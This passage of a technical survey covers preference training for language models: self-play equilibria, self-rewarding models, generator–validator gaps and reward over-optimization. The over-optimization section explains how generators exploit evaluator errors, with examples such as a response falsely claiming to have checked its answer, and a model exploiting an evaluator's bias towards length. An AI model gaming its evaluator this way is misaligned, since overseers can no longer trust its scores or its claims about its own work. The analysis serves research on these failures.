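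The generator trained only to beat a fixed opponent, the starting model, did worse against that model than any other generator in the table. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the evaluator's predictions for this one opponent. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the generator also did worse on its training objective. It scored 93.3% against the starting model on the training evaluator's preference probability, adjusted for the KL penalties, compared with 98.1% for self-play. A generator that wins nine in ten comparisons against a weak opponent has little reward left to gain, whereas comparisons with an improving opponent stay informative.

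The results don't show that aiming for an equilibrium is better than maximizing a score. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches use different evaluators, and that they wanted to illustrate the method, not prove it superior. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one. The results also depend on the judge, and an equilibrium under the training evaluator's preferences may not be one under another judge's. With KL penalties taken into account, self-play's win rate against the baseline was 74.1% according to the training evaluator and 48.9% according to PaLM 2.

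### From multiplicative weights to a squared loss

Wu and colleagues turned the multiplicative-weights update into a loss that needs no reinforcement learning. Their method, *self-play preference optimization* (SPPO), starts from

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t | x)) / Z.

Dividing by π_t(y | x) and taking logarithms gives

log[π_{t+1}(y | x)/π_t(y | x)] = η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z.

The right-hand side is a target for the change in the response's log probability. One can therefore sample responses from π_t, estimate their win rates and train the next generator to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Estimating log Z would take more samples and evaluator calls, so Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2, which leaves

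(log[π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)] − η(P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2))².

Under SPPO, a response with a win rate of 1/2 should keep its probability, one that wins more often should become more likely, and one that wins less often, less likely. DPO and IPO train only the relative probability of two responses, whereas SPPO gives each response its own target. A fall in the preferred response's probability therefore counts as an error under SPPO.

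In the original running example, with a uniform generator and η = 2, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.633, 0.467 and 0.400. The exact update multiplies their probabilities by e^1.267, e^0.933 and e^0.8, or 3.55, 2.54 and 2.23, and rescaling gives 0.427, 0.306 and 0.268. The constant η/2 = 1 is a good approximation of log Z, which is 1.02. The targets under the simplified loss correspond to probabilities of 0.435, 0.312 and 0.273. These sum to 1.02, so no generator can match them exactly, but the error is small.

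The approximation fails at the step size in the experiments, η = 1,000. Minimizing the simplified loss would require A's log probability to rise by 133, but raising its probability from 1/3 to 1 adds only 1.1. A long response starts with a much lower probability, so its log probability can rise further, but the constant is still wrong in general. Wu and colleagues calculate that log Z is close to η/2 if every preference is a coin toss and, for steps this large, close to η if the responses have a strict order. They chose η/2 because disordered preferences were part of their motivation.

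Their convergence guarantee doesn't cover the experiments either. It applies to the average of all the generators, requires an exact fit in every round and uses a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The experiments used three rounds, a very large step size and no averaging. It is more useful to think of SPPO as a relative of the policy gradient, a connection Wu and colleagues also draw. At the start of each round, when π equals π_t, the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the policy gradient with the win rate as reward and 1/2 as baseline. As training proceeds, the gradient of the squared loss shrinks for responses that approach their targets.

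### SPPO's results from 2024

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model, on about 20,000 prompts per round. The generator wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Wu and colleagues kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and estimated each one's win rate by averaging its preference probabilities against all five. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. The starting model scored 17.1.

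| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| DPO, repeated | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| IPO, repeated | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 22.9% to 38.8% after three rounds of SPPO. These were strong results for models of that size in 2024. SPPO, DPO and IPO gave similar results after one round, and much of the later gap arose because the DPO and IPO generators got worse. Another team's model, trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and PairRM, reached 26.4%, so Wu and colleagues' DPO runs may understate how well DPO can perform. Estimating win rates from two responses instead of five hardly changed the final result (28.3% against 28.5%).

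PairRM ranked the final generators differently, preferring the third-round IPO generator's responses to the third-round SPPO generator's 55.2% of the time. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, so the SPPO generator was not at an equilibrium under the preferences it was trained on. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses, since IPO's responses averaged 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO's. If so, SPPO did better on AlpacaEval partly because it stayed further from the equilibrium of PairRM's game.

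### Direct Nash Optimization and online IPO

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same kind of update but fits it on pairs of responses, so Z cancels as it does in DPO. In theory, the loss is cross-entropy with a soft label, which is the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current generator. With a uniform generator, the label for A over C is σ(0.633 − 0.400) = 0.56. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so even a response that always wins gets a label of only 0.73 against one that always loses.

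In their experiments, Rosset and colleagues used hard labels and the DPO loss, with the current generator as the reference model. They argue that accurate win rates aren't available in practice, and that multiplying both the win rates and the penalty by a constant leaves the ideal update unchanged while moving the labels towards 0 and 1. They also kept only pairs with a wide margin, so that hard labels would be less of a distortion. The generator wrote several responses per prompt, and GPT-4 added one and judged them all. A 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%. This is better evidence for learning from a strong teacher than for the theory of equilibria, because a much stronger model supplied the verdicts and some of the responses, and a closely related model graded the test.

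Rosset and colleagues also prove that, if each update is exact, every new generator beats or ties with the previous one, which they call monotonic improvement. But if preferences form a cycle, a series of wins can lead back to the first generator. In the cyclic example, a generator that always writes B loses to one that always writes A, which loses to one that always writes C, which loses to the first. The updates in Rosset and colleagues' method are too gradual to jump from one response to another like this, but wins over the previous version still don't establish progress over the whole series. Testing each generator against several earlier versions would be more convincing.

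*Online IPO*, also from 2024, reaches the penalized equilibrium with a smaller change to an existing method. Ordinary IPO makes the generator's gaps match differences between win rates against a fixed opponent. The online version repeatedly samples both responses from the current generator, so the win rates are always against the latest policy. If training settles, the generator satisfies

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − log[π(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x)] = (P(y ≻ π | x) − P(y' ≻ π | x))/β

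for every pair of responses. This is the condition for the equilibrium of the penalized game. It doesn't guarantee that training settles, since plain self-play can oscillate around an equilibrium. According to Wu and colleagues, the team behind online IPO also proposed IPO-MD, which samples the responses from a mixture similar to the one in Nash-MD.

### A Markov chain instead of a game

More recent work questions whether the equilibrium is the right target. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that a Nash equilibrium prepares for the worst possible opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than a generator needs to be. They propose a random walk over responses. From the current response y, the next response y' has probability

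proportional to π_ref(y' | x) · exp(U(y, y')),

where U grows with the preference for y' over y. The walk therefore tends to move to preferred responses, and the aligned generator is the distribution that it settles into, in which one more step changes nothing.

If U is the log-odds that y' beats y, exp(U) is the odds. In the cyclic example with a uniform reference model, a walk at A has weights of 1 for staying there, 0.25 for moving to B and 1.5 for moving to C, which give probabilities of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.55. Starting from the reference model, one step gives overall probabilities of 0.422 for A, 0.286 for B and 0.291 for C. The walk settles at 0.403, 0.275 and 0.322.

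Koriyama and Liang prove that the distance to this final distribution shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, and that this guaranteed proportion is larger the closer U is to a sum of separate terms for the two responses. The Bradley–Terry model has that form when U is the log-odds. In the cyclic example, the best-fitting sum differs from U by up to 0.88, and the theorem guarantees that each step leaves at most 83% of the remaining distance. The first two steps each leave less than half.

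They also compare the walk with a simple iterative procedure for the Nash equilibrium. If U is exactly a sum of separate terms, both methods give the same generator as ordinary reward training. If U departs only slightly from that form, both begin with a step that closely approximates reward training on average preferences, then make nearly the same correction for the departure. Both make almost all of that correction by the second step, so two rounds of training might be enough when each round takes a lot of compute. These mathematical results are about exact distributions, so an experiment is needed to test whether two rounds suffice for a language model with sampling noise and an imperfect evaluator.

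### Counting the bad comparisons more heavily

Another objection to the payoff is that a response that half the population loves and half detests can have the same average preference probability as one that everyone finds acceptable. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a *risk measure*, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure averages only the worst third of comparisons. In the original running example, with a uniform opponent, B's average win rate is 0.467 and C's is 0.400. Counting only the worst third ranks C above B, because C's lowest win rate is 0.3 (against B) and B's is 0.2 (against A).

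This means that the two players' payoffs no longer sum to 1. Suppose that a response wins half of its comparisons with certainty and loses the other half with certainty. The worst half then averages 0 for both the player who writes it and the opponent. Horwitz and colleagues show that training still needs only one generator, rather than a separate one for each player. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to their risk measures, so the adjusted payoffs that the two players assign to a response differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to the reward of every response doesn't change which generator is best, so both players face the same problem, and self-play with a single generator can find the equilibrium.

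The method can apply a risk measure to opponents, groups of annotators, prompts or the generator's sampled responses. Only risk over opponents or annotators changes the equilibrium for a given prompt. Risk over annotators addresses diverse tastes more directly, because it penalizes a response that one group strongly dislikes, whether or not preferences form a cycle. It requires data that record which group each judgment came from.

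Estimating risk from a few samples is harder than estimating an average. The worst third of five comparisons gives a biased estimate of the worst third of all comparisons, and smaller training steps don't remove the bias. Horwitz and colleagues add a second, faster process that tracks and corrects this bias. Their guarantee of fast convergence also needs a KL penalty above a threshold that depends on the risk measure. They report that risk-adjusted generators improved consistently on safety, including on types of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in ordinary win rate. They describe this as robustness without a loss in performance, but a drop too small to reach significance could still be real.

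## One model as both generator and evaluator

In self-play, the generator is its own opponent, but a separate evaluator still compares the two responses. Developers can instead have the generator make the comparison, which saves the memory and training that a second model needs. The evaluator then changes whenever the generator does, which can make its comparisons better or worse.

Developers can get preferences from a generator in three ways. They can prompt it to rate its own responses, compute an *implicit score* from the probabilities it assigns to those responses, or train it to both write and judge in the same run, with a reward for each task.

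| Arrangement | Where the preference comes from | How it returns to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judging | a written score, or the probability of "Yes" | the best and worst responses form a hard-labelled pair for DPO |
| Implicit score | the sigmoid of the difference between two log-ratios to the reference model | a label on a pair, or a target for the scaled gap |
| Joint training | scores that the model writes for a group of its responses | rewards in GRPO, plus a reward for matching known rankings |

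### A score out of five

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of using one model as both generator and evaluator in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The human rankings behind the judging examples had no scores or reasons, so an earlier version of the model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the human ranking.

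In each round, a fixed chat model writes new prompts and the generator writes four responses to each. The generator then writes a short justification for each response and scores it from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. The software averages three scores per response, takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as winner and loser, and trains on the pair with DPO. If the scores tie, it drops the pair. The loss uses only which response won, not the scores.

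Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its average response length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

The model's judging also improved, which was the more surprising claim. Its scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it was trained on any judging examples, 78.7% after that training, and 81.7% after the two rounds of DPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from data that people had ranked. The DPO rounds contained no judging examples, yet agreement rose by another three percentage points. However, the test set had only 541 examples, so that gain is not much larger than sampling error.

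The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues think the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

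### The probability of "Yes"

Whole-number scores often tie, especially when a small model writes them. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reading a probability instead. Here IPO stands for *implicit preference optimization*, which is unrelated to the identity preference optimization of earlier sections. The software shows the model a prompt and one response, asks whether the response is suitable, and normalizes the probability of "Yes" against that of "No", as with answer letters. In one example, a correct function for Fibonacci numbers gets 0.67 and a version with a wrong special case gets 0.35.

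These two numbers could give a preference probability in more than one way. Dividing 0.67 by their sum, as Feng and colleagues do for reasoning evaluators, gives 0.66. Taking the sigmoid of the difference in log-odds gives 0.79. Garg and colleagues instead rank four responses by the probability of "Yes" and pass the top and bottom ones to DPO as a hard-labelled pair.

On RewardBench, eight instruction-tuned models picked the better response in 60% to 78% of cases with this method and in 17% to 50% when they wrote scores out of five. The written scores often tied, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as a failure, so results far below 50% don't mean that the models preferred the worse responses. The method also used prompts selected for each category of question, which may account for some of its lead.

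In the training experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote responses to 4,000 prompts, and Garg and colleagues compared three sources of preferences. Before training, the model averaged 50.8 over five benchmarks, calculated from its individual results (the paper prints 53.5). Training on its own scores out of five lowered the average to 48.0. Training on a separate reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, raised it to 53.1, and training on the probability of "Yes" raised it to 54.4. This 1.3-point lead over the reward model comes entirely from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints. On the other four benchmarks, the reward model was ahead by 0.3. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model also gave the better result, 14.9 to 13.2. Each result comes from one training run with 500 questions per benchmark, so the reward model and the probability of "Yes" probably did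 about equally well.

### The generator's own probabilities as scores

As the DPO derivation showed, a trained generator is also a Bradley–Terry evaluator, with β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as its score. A generator that is still identical to its reference model assigns a preference probability of 0.5 to every pair, so it can't rank responses until it has been trained on preferences from another source. After that, it can label new responses without an evaluation prompt.

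Training the generator on its own label for the same pair achieves little. If the soft label is the generator's own σ(h), where h is the scaled gap, the gradient is zero. A hard label widens whatever gap the generator already has. Developers can also make the current generator the new reference model, which resets h to zero. Training to a label of 0.8 then adds 1.39 to the previous gap. At the optimum, two rounds of this give the same generator as one round with half the β. This weakens the KL penalty but adds no new information about the pair. Any benefit has to come from the learned preferences generalizing to new prompts and responses.

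*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an even simpler score, the log probability of the response under the current generator, log π_t(y | x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability would be π_t(y | x) / (π_t(y | x) + π_t(y' | x)), so a more likely response counts as a better one. A squared loss trains the next generator to match its log-ratio gap to the difference between the two scores. If β is 1 and the fit is exact, each round squares the odds between any two responses. A generator that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moves to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and then to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

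Rewarding a model for the likelihood it assigns to its own answers can raise its average accuracy, but it can also make its mistakes permanent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and writes its more likely answer 60% of the time. That answer is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30, so the model gets 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54 questions right on average. Training it with this reward until it always writes its more likely answer raises the average to 70. On the other 30 questions, the right answer used to appear in 40% of samples and now never appears, so further rounds of training can't recover it.

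### Training both roles in one run

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's judging directly. It uses GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of data. For mathematics and code problems, a program checks the model's answers. For responses with a known ranking, the model writes a score for each and earns a reward for putting them in the right order. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses, then reads all eight in one prompt and scores them, and these scores become the responses' rewards.

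The reward for ranking is *Kendall's τ*, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. If the true order is A, B, C and the model scores them 9, 4 and 6, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 0.33. Only the order affects τ, so scores of 9, 5 and 1 and scores of 9, 8.9 and 1 both get a τ of 1. When the same model grades its own responses, however, the generator also learns from the spacing between scores, which the ranking reward doesn't measure. GRPO's standardization gives the middle response an advantage of 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

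The model has no obvious incentive to inflate the scores it gives its own responses. The scores are used to train only the responses, not the text in which the scores appear, and adding a point to all eight scores leaves every advantage unchanged. Lu and colleagues also leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps, so that the model learns to rank before its scores are used in training. They use no KL penalty.

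The next table compares URPO with GRPO runs in which a separate evaluator judged the open-ended responses. One evaluator outputs a single score for each response, and the other writes scores for a whole group of responses, as URPO does. AIME is a mathematics competition, and its problems are also included in the mathematics average.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mathematics average | AIME |
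|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, separate evaluator, single scores | 36.4 | 32.1 | 9.6 |
| GRPO, separate evaluator, written scores | 42.2 | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| URPO | 44.8 | 35.7 | 16.5 |

The single model's lead over the better separate evaluator on AlpacaEval is small, but it also appeared with Qwen3-8B (39.3 against 36.8) and with a Llama 3.1 model that had extra training in reasoning (41.5 against 36.2). The lead on AIME is harder to interpret because a program checked the mathematics answers in every run, so the model's own rewards can't have caused it directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge improved the model's reasoning, but with Qwen3-8B the separate evaluator did slightly better on AIME (22.5 against 21.3).

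They also report that the model became a better judge than the evaluator it replaced, scoring 85.2% on RewardBench against 83.6%. A different model scored the 44.8 on AlpacaEval. The better judge was trained without open-ended instructions, so it had never graded its own responses for a reward, and it scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. A model trained without the ranked responses scored 62.4% on RewardBench, not far above the untrained model's 57.2%. In these runs, the model learned to judge almost entirely from the outside rankings rather than from grading itself.

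### When a model rejects its own answer

Using one model as both generator and evaluator assumes that its judgments contain information about its writing that its writing probabilities don't. The two can disagree. Google's Gemma-2-2B gives "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. Researchers call this the *generator–validator gap*, where the validator is the same model answering a yes-or-no question about a proposed answer.

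Earlier work measured how often the model accepts its own top answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure that also covers unlikely answers. It is the Pearson correlation, across all questions and candidate answers, between the log-odds of the answer's first token when the model writes and the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" when it judges. The paper's tables report this correlation on a scale where 100 means that one set of log-odds rises in a straight line with the other.

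They then train the model to make its judging and writing agree. For two question–answer pairs, they check which answer the model is more likely to write and use a logistic loss to make "Yes" more likely for that one. This trains the judging to follow the writing, and they also tried training the writing to follow the judging. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on naming categories, finding synonyms in context, predicting the last word of a passage, and trivia. For the first two tasks, judging quality is the chance that the model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. For the last two, it is the share of correct answers the model accepts, and the correlation covers only correct answers. Writing quality is 100 times the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place among everything the model might write.

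| Task | Correlation, before and after | Judging, before and after | Writing, before and after | Writing after the reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 76.4 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 93.5 | 19.4 → 22.1 | 43.1 |
| Synonyms | 58.4 → 76.6 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 17.9 → below 1 | 19.2 |
| Last word | 6.1 → 60.0 | 90.8 → 67.7 | 79.0 → 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Trivia | 19.4 → 56.8 | 63.7 → 39.8 | 52.8 → 9.6 | 17.0 |

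Averaged over models and tasks, the correlation rose by 31.8 points. The abstract's statement that the method closes the gap "by 31.8%" refers to these points, not a share of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as mild, which fits the category task and the Llama models' writing on the last two tasks. It doesn't fit Gemma on trivia, where the model's writing and judging became much more consistent with each other but both got worse, as can happen when a model makes the same mistakes in both roles.

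### Allowing for rare answers

Some of the gap is not a fault. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct, but nobody should expect a model to write them equally often. Similarly, when a model is asked to name a noble gas, the probabilities it gives the seven correct answers can total at most 1, even if it would accept each of them with near certainty.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore correct the writing score for how common an answer is. They imagine an agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. Its probability of writing y is then the probability that it believes y correct, times the average chance that it says y when it believes so. Now ask the same agent for a wrong answer. Its probability of writing y is the probability that it believes y incorrect, times the average chance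 that it says y in that case. If the two average chances are equal, they cancel when we divide one probability by the other, and what remains is the odds that y is correct. The corrected score is thus

log p(y | asked for a correct answer) − log p(y | asked for an incorrect answer).

Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to helium being a noble gas and the same to oganesson, but is a hundred times as likely to mention helium. When asked for a noble gas, it writes helium with probability 0.297 and oganesson with 0.00297. When asked for something that isn't one, it writes them with probabilities 0.003 and 0.00003. For each element, the first probability is 99 times the second, so both get a corrected score of 4.6, the log-odds of 0.99. A version that takes less compute subtracts the answer's log probability without any prompt from its log probability with the prompt.

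The lower-compute correction alone, with no training, raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval from 16 to 44. But it doesn't always help. For Gemma-4-31b-it on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, it lowered the correlation from 34 to 22, and the full correction raised it only to 39.

The training method, FLORA, ranks two answers to the same prompt by the evaluator's log-odds of "Yes" and trains the generator to give the higher-ranked one a higher corrected score. It also trains both roles on correctness labels, which some answers have. After this training, Gemma-4-31b-it's corrected scores ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in 94% of cases on HumanEval, up from 73%, and the correlation reached 76. Ordinary training on the labels, without the preference loss, achieved 85%. With Qwen-3.5-9B on the same exercises, ordinary training did better than FLORA, at 94%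 against 89%.

Unlike in RankAlign's results, judging stayed as accurate as before or improved. However, the 2026 study evaluates how the model ranks fixed sets of answers, many written by other models. It doesn't show that the answers the model would write first, which are the ones users read, got better.

### Shared errors, or easier checking?

The main objection to self-judging is that the generator and evaluator share parameters, and therefore mistakes. If the model has learned something false, it generates the false statement and then rates it highly. Training on that rating makes the model more likely to generate the statement again, as with the 30 wrong answers in the earlier example.

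How much an evaluator helps depends on how often it is right where the generator is wrong, whether or not the two share parameters. Suppose again that a model's preferred answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and training moves it fully to whichever answer the evaluator prefers. A separate evaluator that is right 80% of the time, regardless of what the generator would answer, corrects 24 of the 30 mistakes and spoils 14 of the 70 right answers, which leaves 80 right. A model that judges its own answers also reaches 80 if it accepts all 70 right answers and corrects 10 of the 30 mistakes. If it corrects none, it stays at 70.

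The usual reply is that catching mistakes is easier than avoiding them. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and counting brackets is easier than composing the email. But checking a trivia answer takes much the same memory as producing it. The last column of the RankAlign table partly fits this distinction. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma to write answers that follow its own judgments, the figure for the correct category rose from 19.4 to 43.1, while the figure for the correct trivia answer fell from 52.8 to 17.0. Their 2026 study deliberately chose tasks on which models judge better than they write, so it shows gains under that condition but doesn't measure how common the condition is.

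Comparisons with separate evaluators suggest that an evaluator's ability matters more than whether it is separate from the generator. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the self-judge of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with AutoJ, an existing evaluator. Results were roughly the same as with self-judging when they used the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ, and clearly better with the 13-billion-parameter version. These results and the near-ties in the other two comparisons show no sign of a large penalty for self-judging among models of similar ability. None of these experiments tested the objection's prediction that the self-judge makes errors on the same questions as the generator.

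Many models that judge their own responses are also trained with help from another model. This makes the objection harder to test, because a model that has learned to judge from a stronger one may catch mistakes it would have missed alone. Wang and colleagues trained their model on judgments for which GPT-4o had scored the responses. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-70B-Instruct supplied the judging examples for the self-rewarding baseline.

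Another response is consistency regularization, used in the 2024 method CREAM, which Wang and colleagues list among the attempts to improve self-judging. Such methods discourage training on verdicts that change when the model judges again, so they can't remove errors that the model consistently repeats. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, every version of a model prefers the better response in 80 and the worse one in 10, and the verdict is a coin toss in the last 10. Training on all 100 pairs gives 15 wrong labels on average, or 15%. Dropping the 10 disputed pairs lowers the error rate to 11%, but leaves the 10 wrong labels on which every version agrees.

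### Winners and losers grow alike

Even with a good judge, repeated self-training can run short of useful pairs because the winner and loser come from the same generator, and its worst responses improve as it does. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds of self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between winners and losers shrank to a ninth of its initial size, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became much more similar.

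They explain the effect through the DPO gradient, which contains the difference ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x). Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two responses' representations, so the gradient vanishes as the representations converge. The constant depends on the pair, so the proof doesn't show how quickly this happens. In their runs, training slowed but didn't collapse. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 13.3% to 19.9%, while the Arena-Hard score fell in the last round, from 9.4 to 8.8.

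Noise in the labels may matter as much as the size of the gradient. Suppose the error in a score difference has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge then ranks two responses correctly 96% of the time when the true gap is 1.8 points, but only 58% of the time when it is 0.2 points. At the start of training on a pair, hard-label DPO has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to the scaled gap in both cases. Soft labels of 0.96 and 0.58 would give gradients of 0.46 and 0.08, so the generator would learn less from pairs the judge was less certain about. Self-rewarding methods that keep only the winner discard the preference probability, which would move toward 0.5 as the gap between responses shrank.

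Wang and colleagues instead widen the gap by using other versions of the model. In each round, the current generator and the initial one each write seven responses, and the current one scores them all. The winner is the current generator's best response, and the loser is the worst of the fourteen, which usually comes from the initial generator if quality has risen. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" generator, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the current winner, it replaces that winner, and the current generator trains again on the revised pairs.

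Two rounds of this gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the old losers, since four rounds without the future generator reached 25.7%. Training the generator to avoid these responses helped even though it had mostly stopped writing them. The benefit varied a lot between models, from 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 3.1 for Llama-3.1-70B and almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4o graded these benchmarks and had also helped select the examples from which the self-judges learned, so some of the improvement may be a closer match to GPT-4o's preferences.

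## What happens to the evaluator's judgment under training pressure

Training a generator against an evaluator rewards the evaluator's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. *Over-optimization* occurs when the evaluator's ratings keep rising while quality by an independent standard stalls or falls. This happens partly because training favors responses that the evaluator rates highly, and these are more likely to be overrated than responses in general. Each update also moves the generator towards responses unlike those the evaluator was trained on, which it rates less reliably.

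### How selection favours errors

Best-of-n sampling shows the first process without any training. The generator writes n responses, and the software keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. Suppose quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error, because a response can score highest by being good or by being overrated. If these scores are log-odds, a lead of 2.50 over an average response gives a predicted preference probability of 0.92, but the true lead of 1.25 gives 0.78.

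Quality still rises here, at half the rate of the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with errors like these, quality should keep rising as the score does. Quality can fall only with a different kind of error. The last column of the table shows the result when 1% of responses contain a feature that always earns the top score, such as a false claim to have checked the answer, and these responses have a quality of −1. The other columns show the case without this feature.

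| n | KL divergence | Score of the winner | Quality | Error | Quality, with 1% badly overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.77 |

The response the evaluator rates highest out of 16 samples is better than one picked at random, but with 256 samples it is worse, because 92% of the winners have the feature the evaluator overrates.

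### Why a good test result offers little protection

A fixed test set measures the evaluator's average error on its responses, but training changes how often the generator writes each response. If the generator comes to write a response 100 times as often, any error in rating it matters 100 times as much. In the example, only 2% of random pairs include the overrated feature, so overrating it can lower the evaluator's test accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

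Calibration doesn't solve this either. Without the overrated feature, halving every score would make the scores correct on average, even for winners, but the software would still pick the same responses. Gao and colleagues rescaled their evaluators' scores after their experiments and note that this doesn't affect best-of-n. A correction fitted to the original generator's responses may also fail on the trained generator's responses.

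*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures an evaluator's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training, and uses a stronger outside model to grade the usefulness. It also counts how often all the responses in a GRPO group get the same reward. An evaluator that does well on a test of clear-cut pairs might still give identical rewards, which leave the generator nothing to learn from.

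### The curves of 2022 and 2024

Measuring over-optimization takes many independent judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores the *gold* standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller evaluators, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller evaluators, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the evaluators' scores and the gold scores.

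The small evaluators' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the evaluator. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The second falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

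Larger evaluators and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Since the gold standard was a GPT-3 reward model, any errors it shared with the small evaluators don't show up in these curves.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate evaluator to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three losses, DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SLiC, each with seven settings of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence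 grew, win rates rose and then fell. Generators with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Generators trained with IPO drifted less and were less prone to this decline. The smallest model's win rates fell almost at once.

In their results, models of the same size showed no visible relation between the test accuracy of the implicit score and how well the generator wrote.

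### Measurements with language models as evaluators

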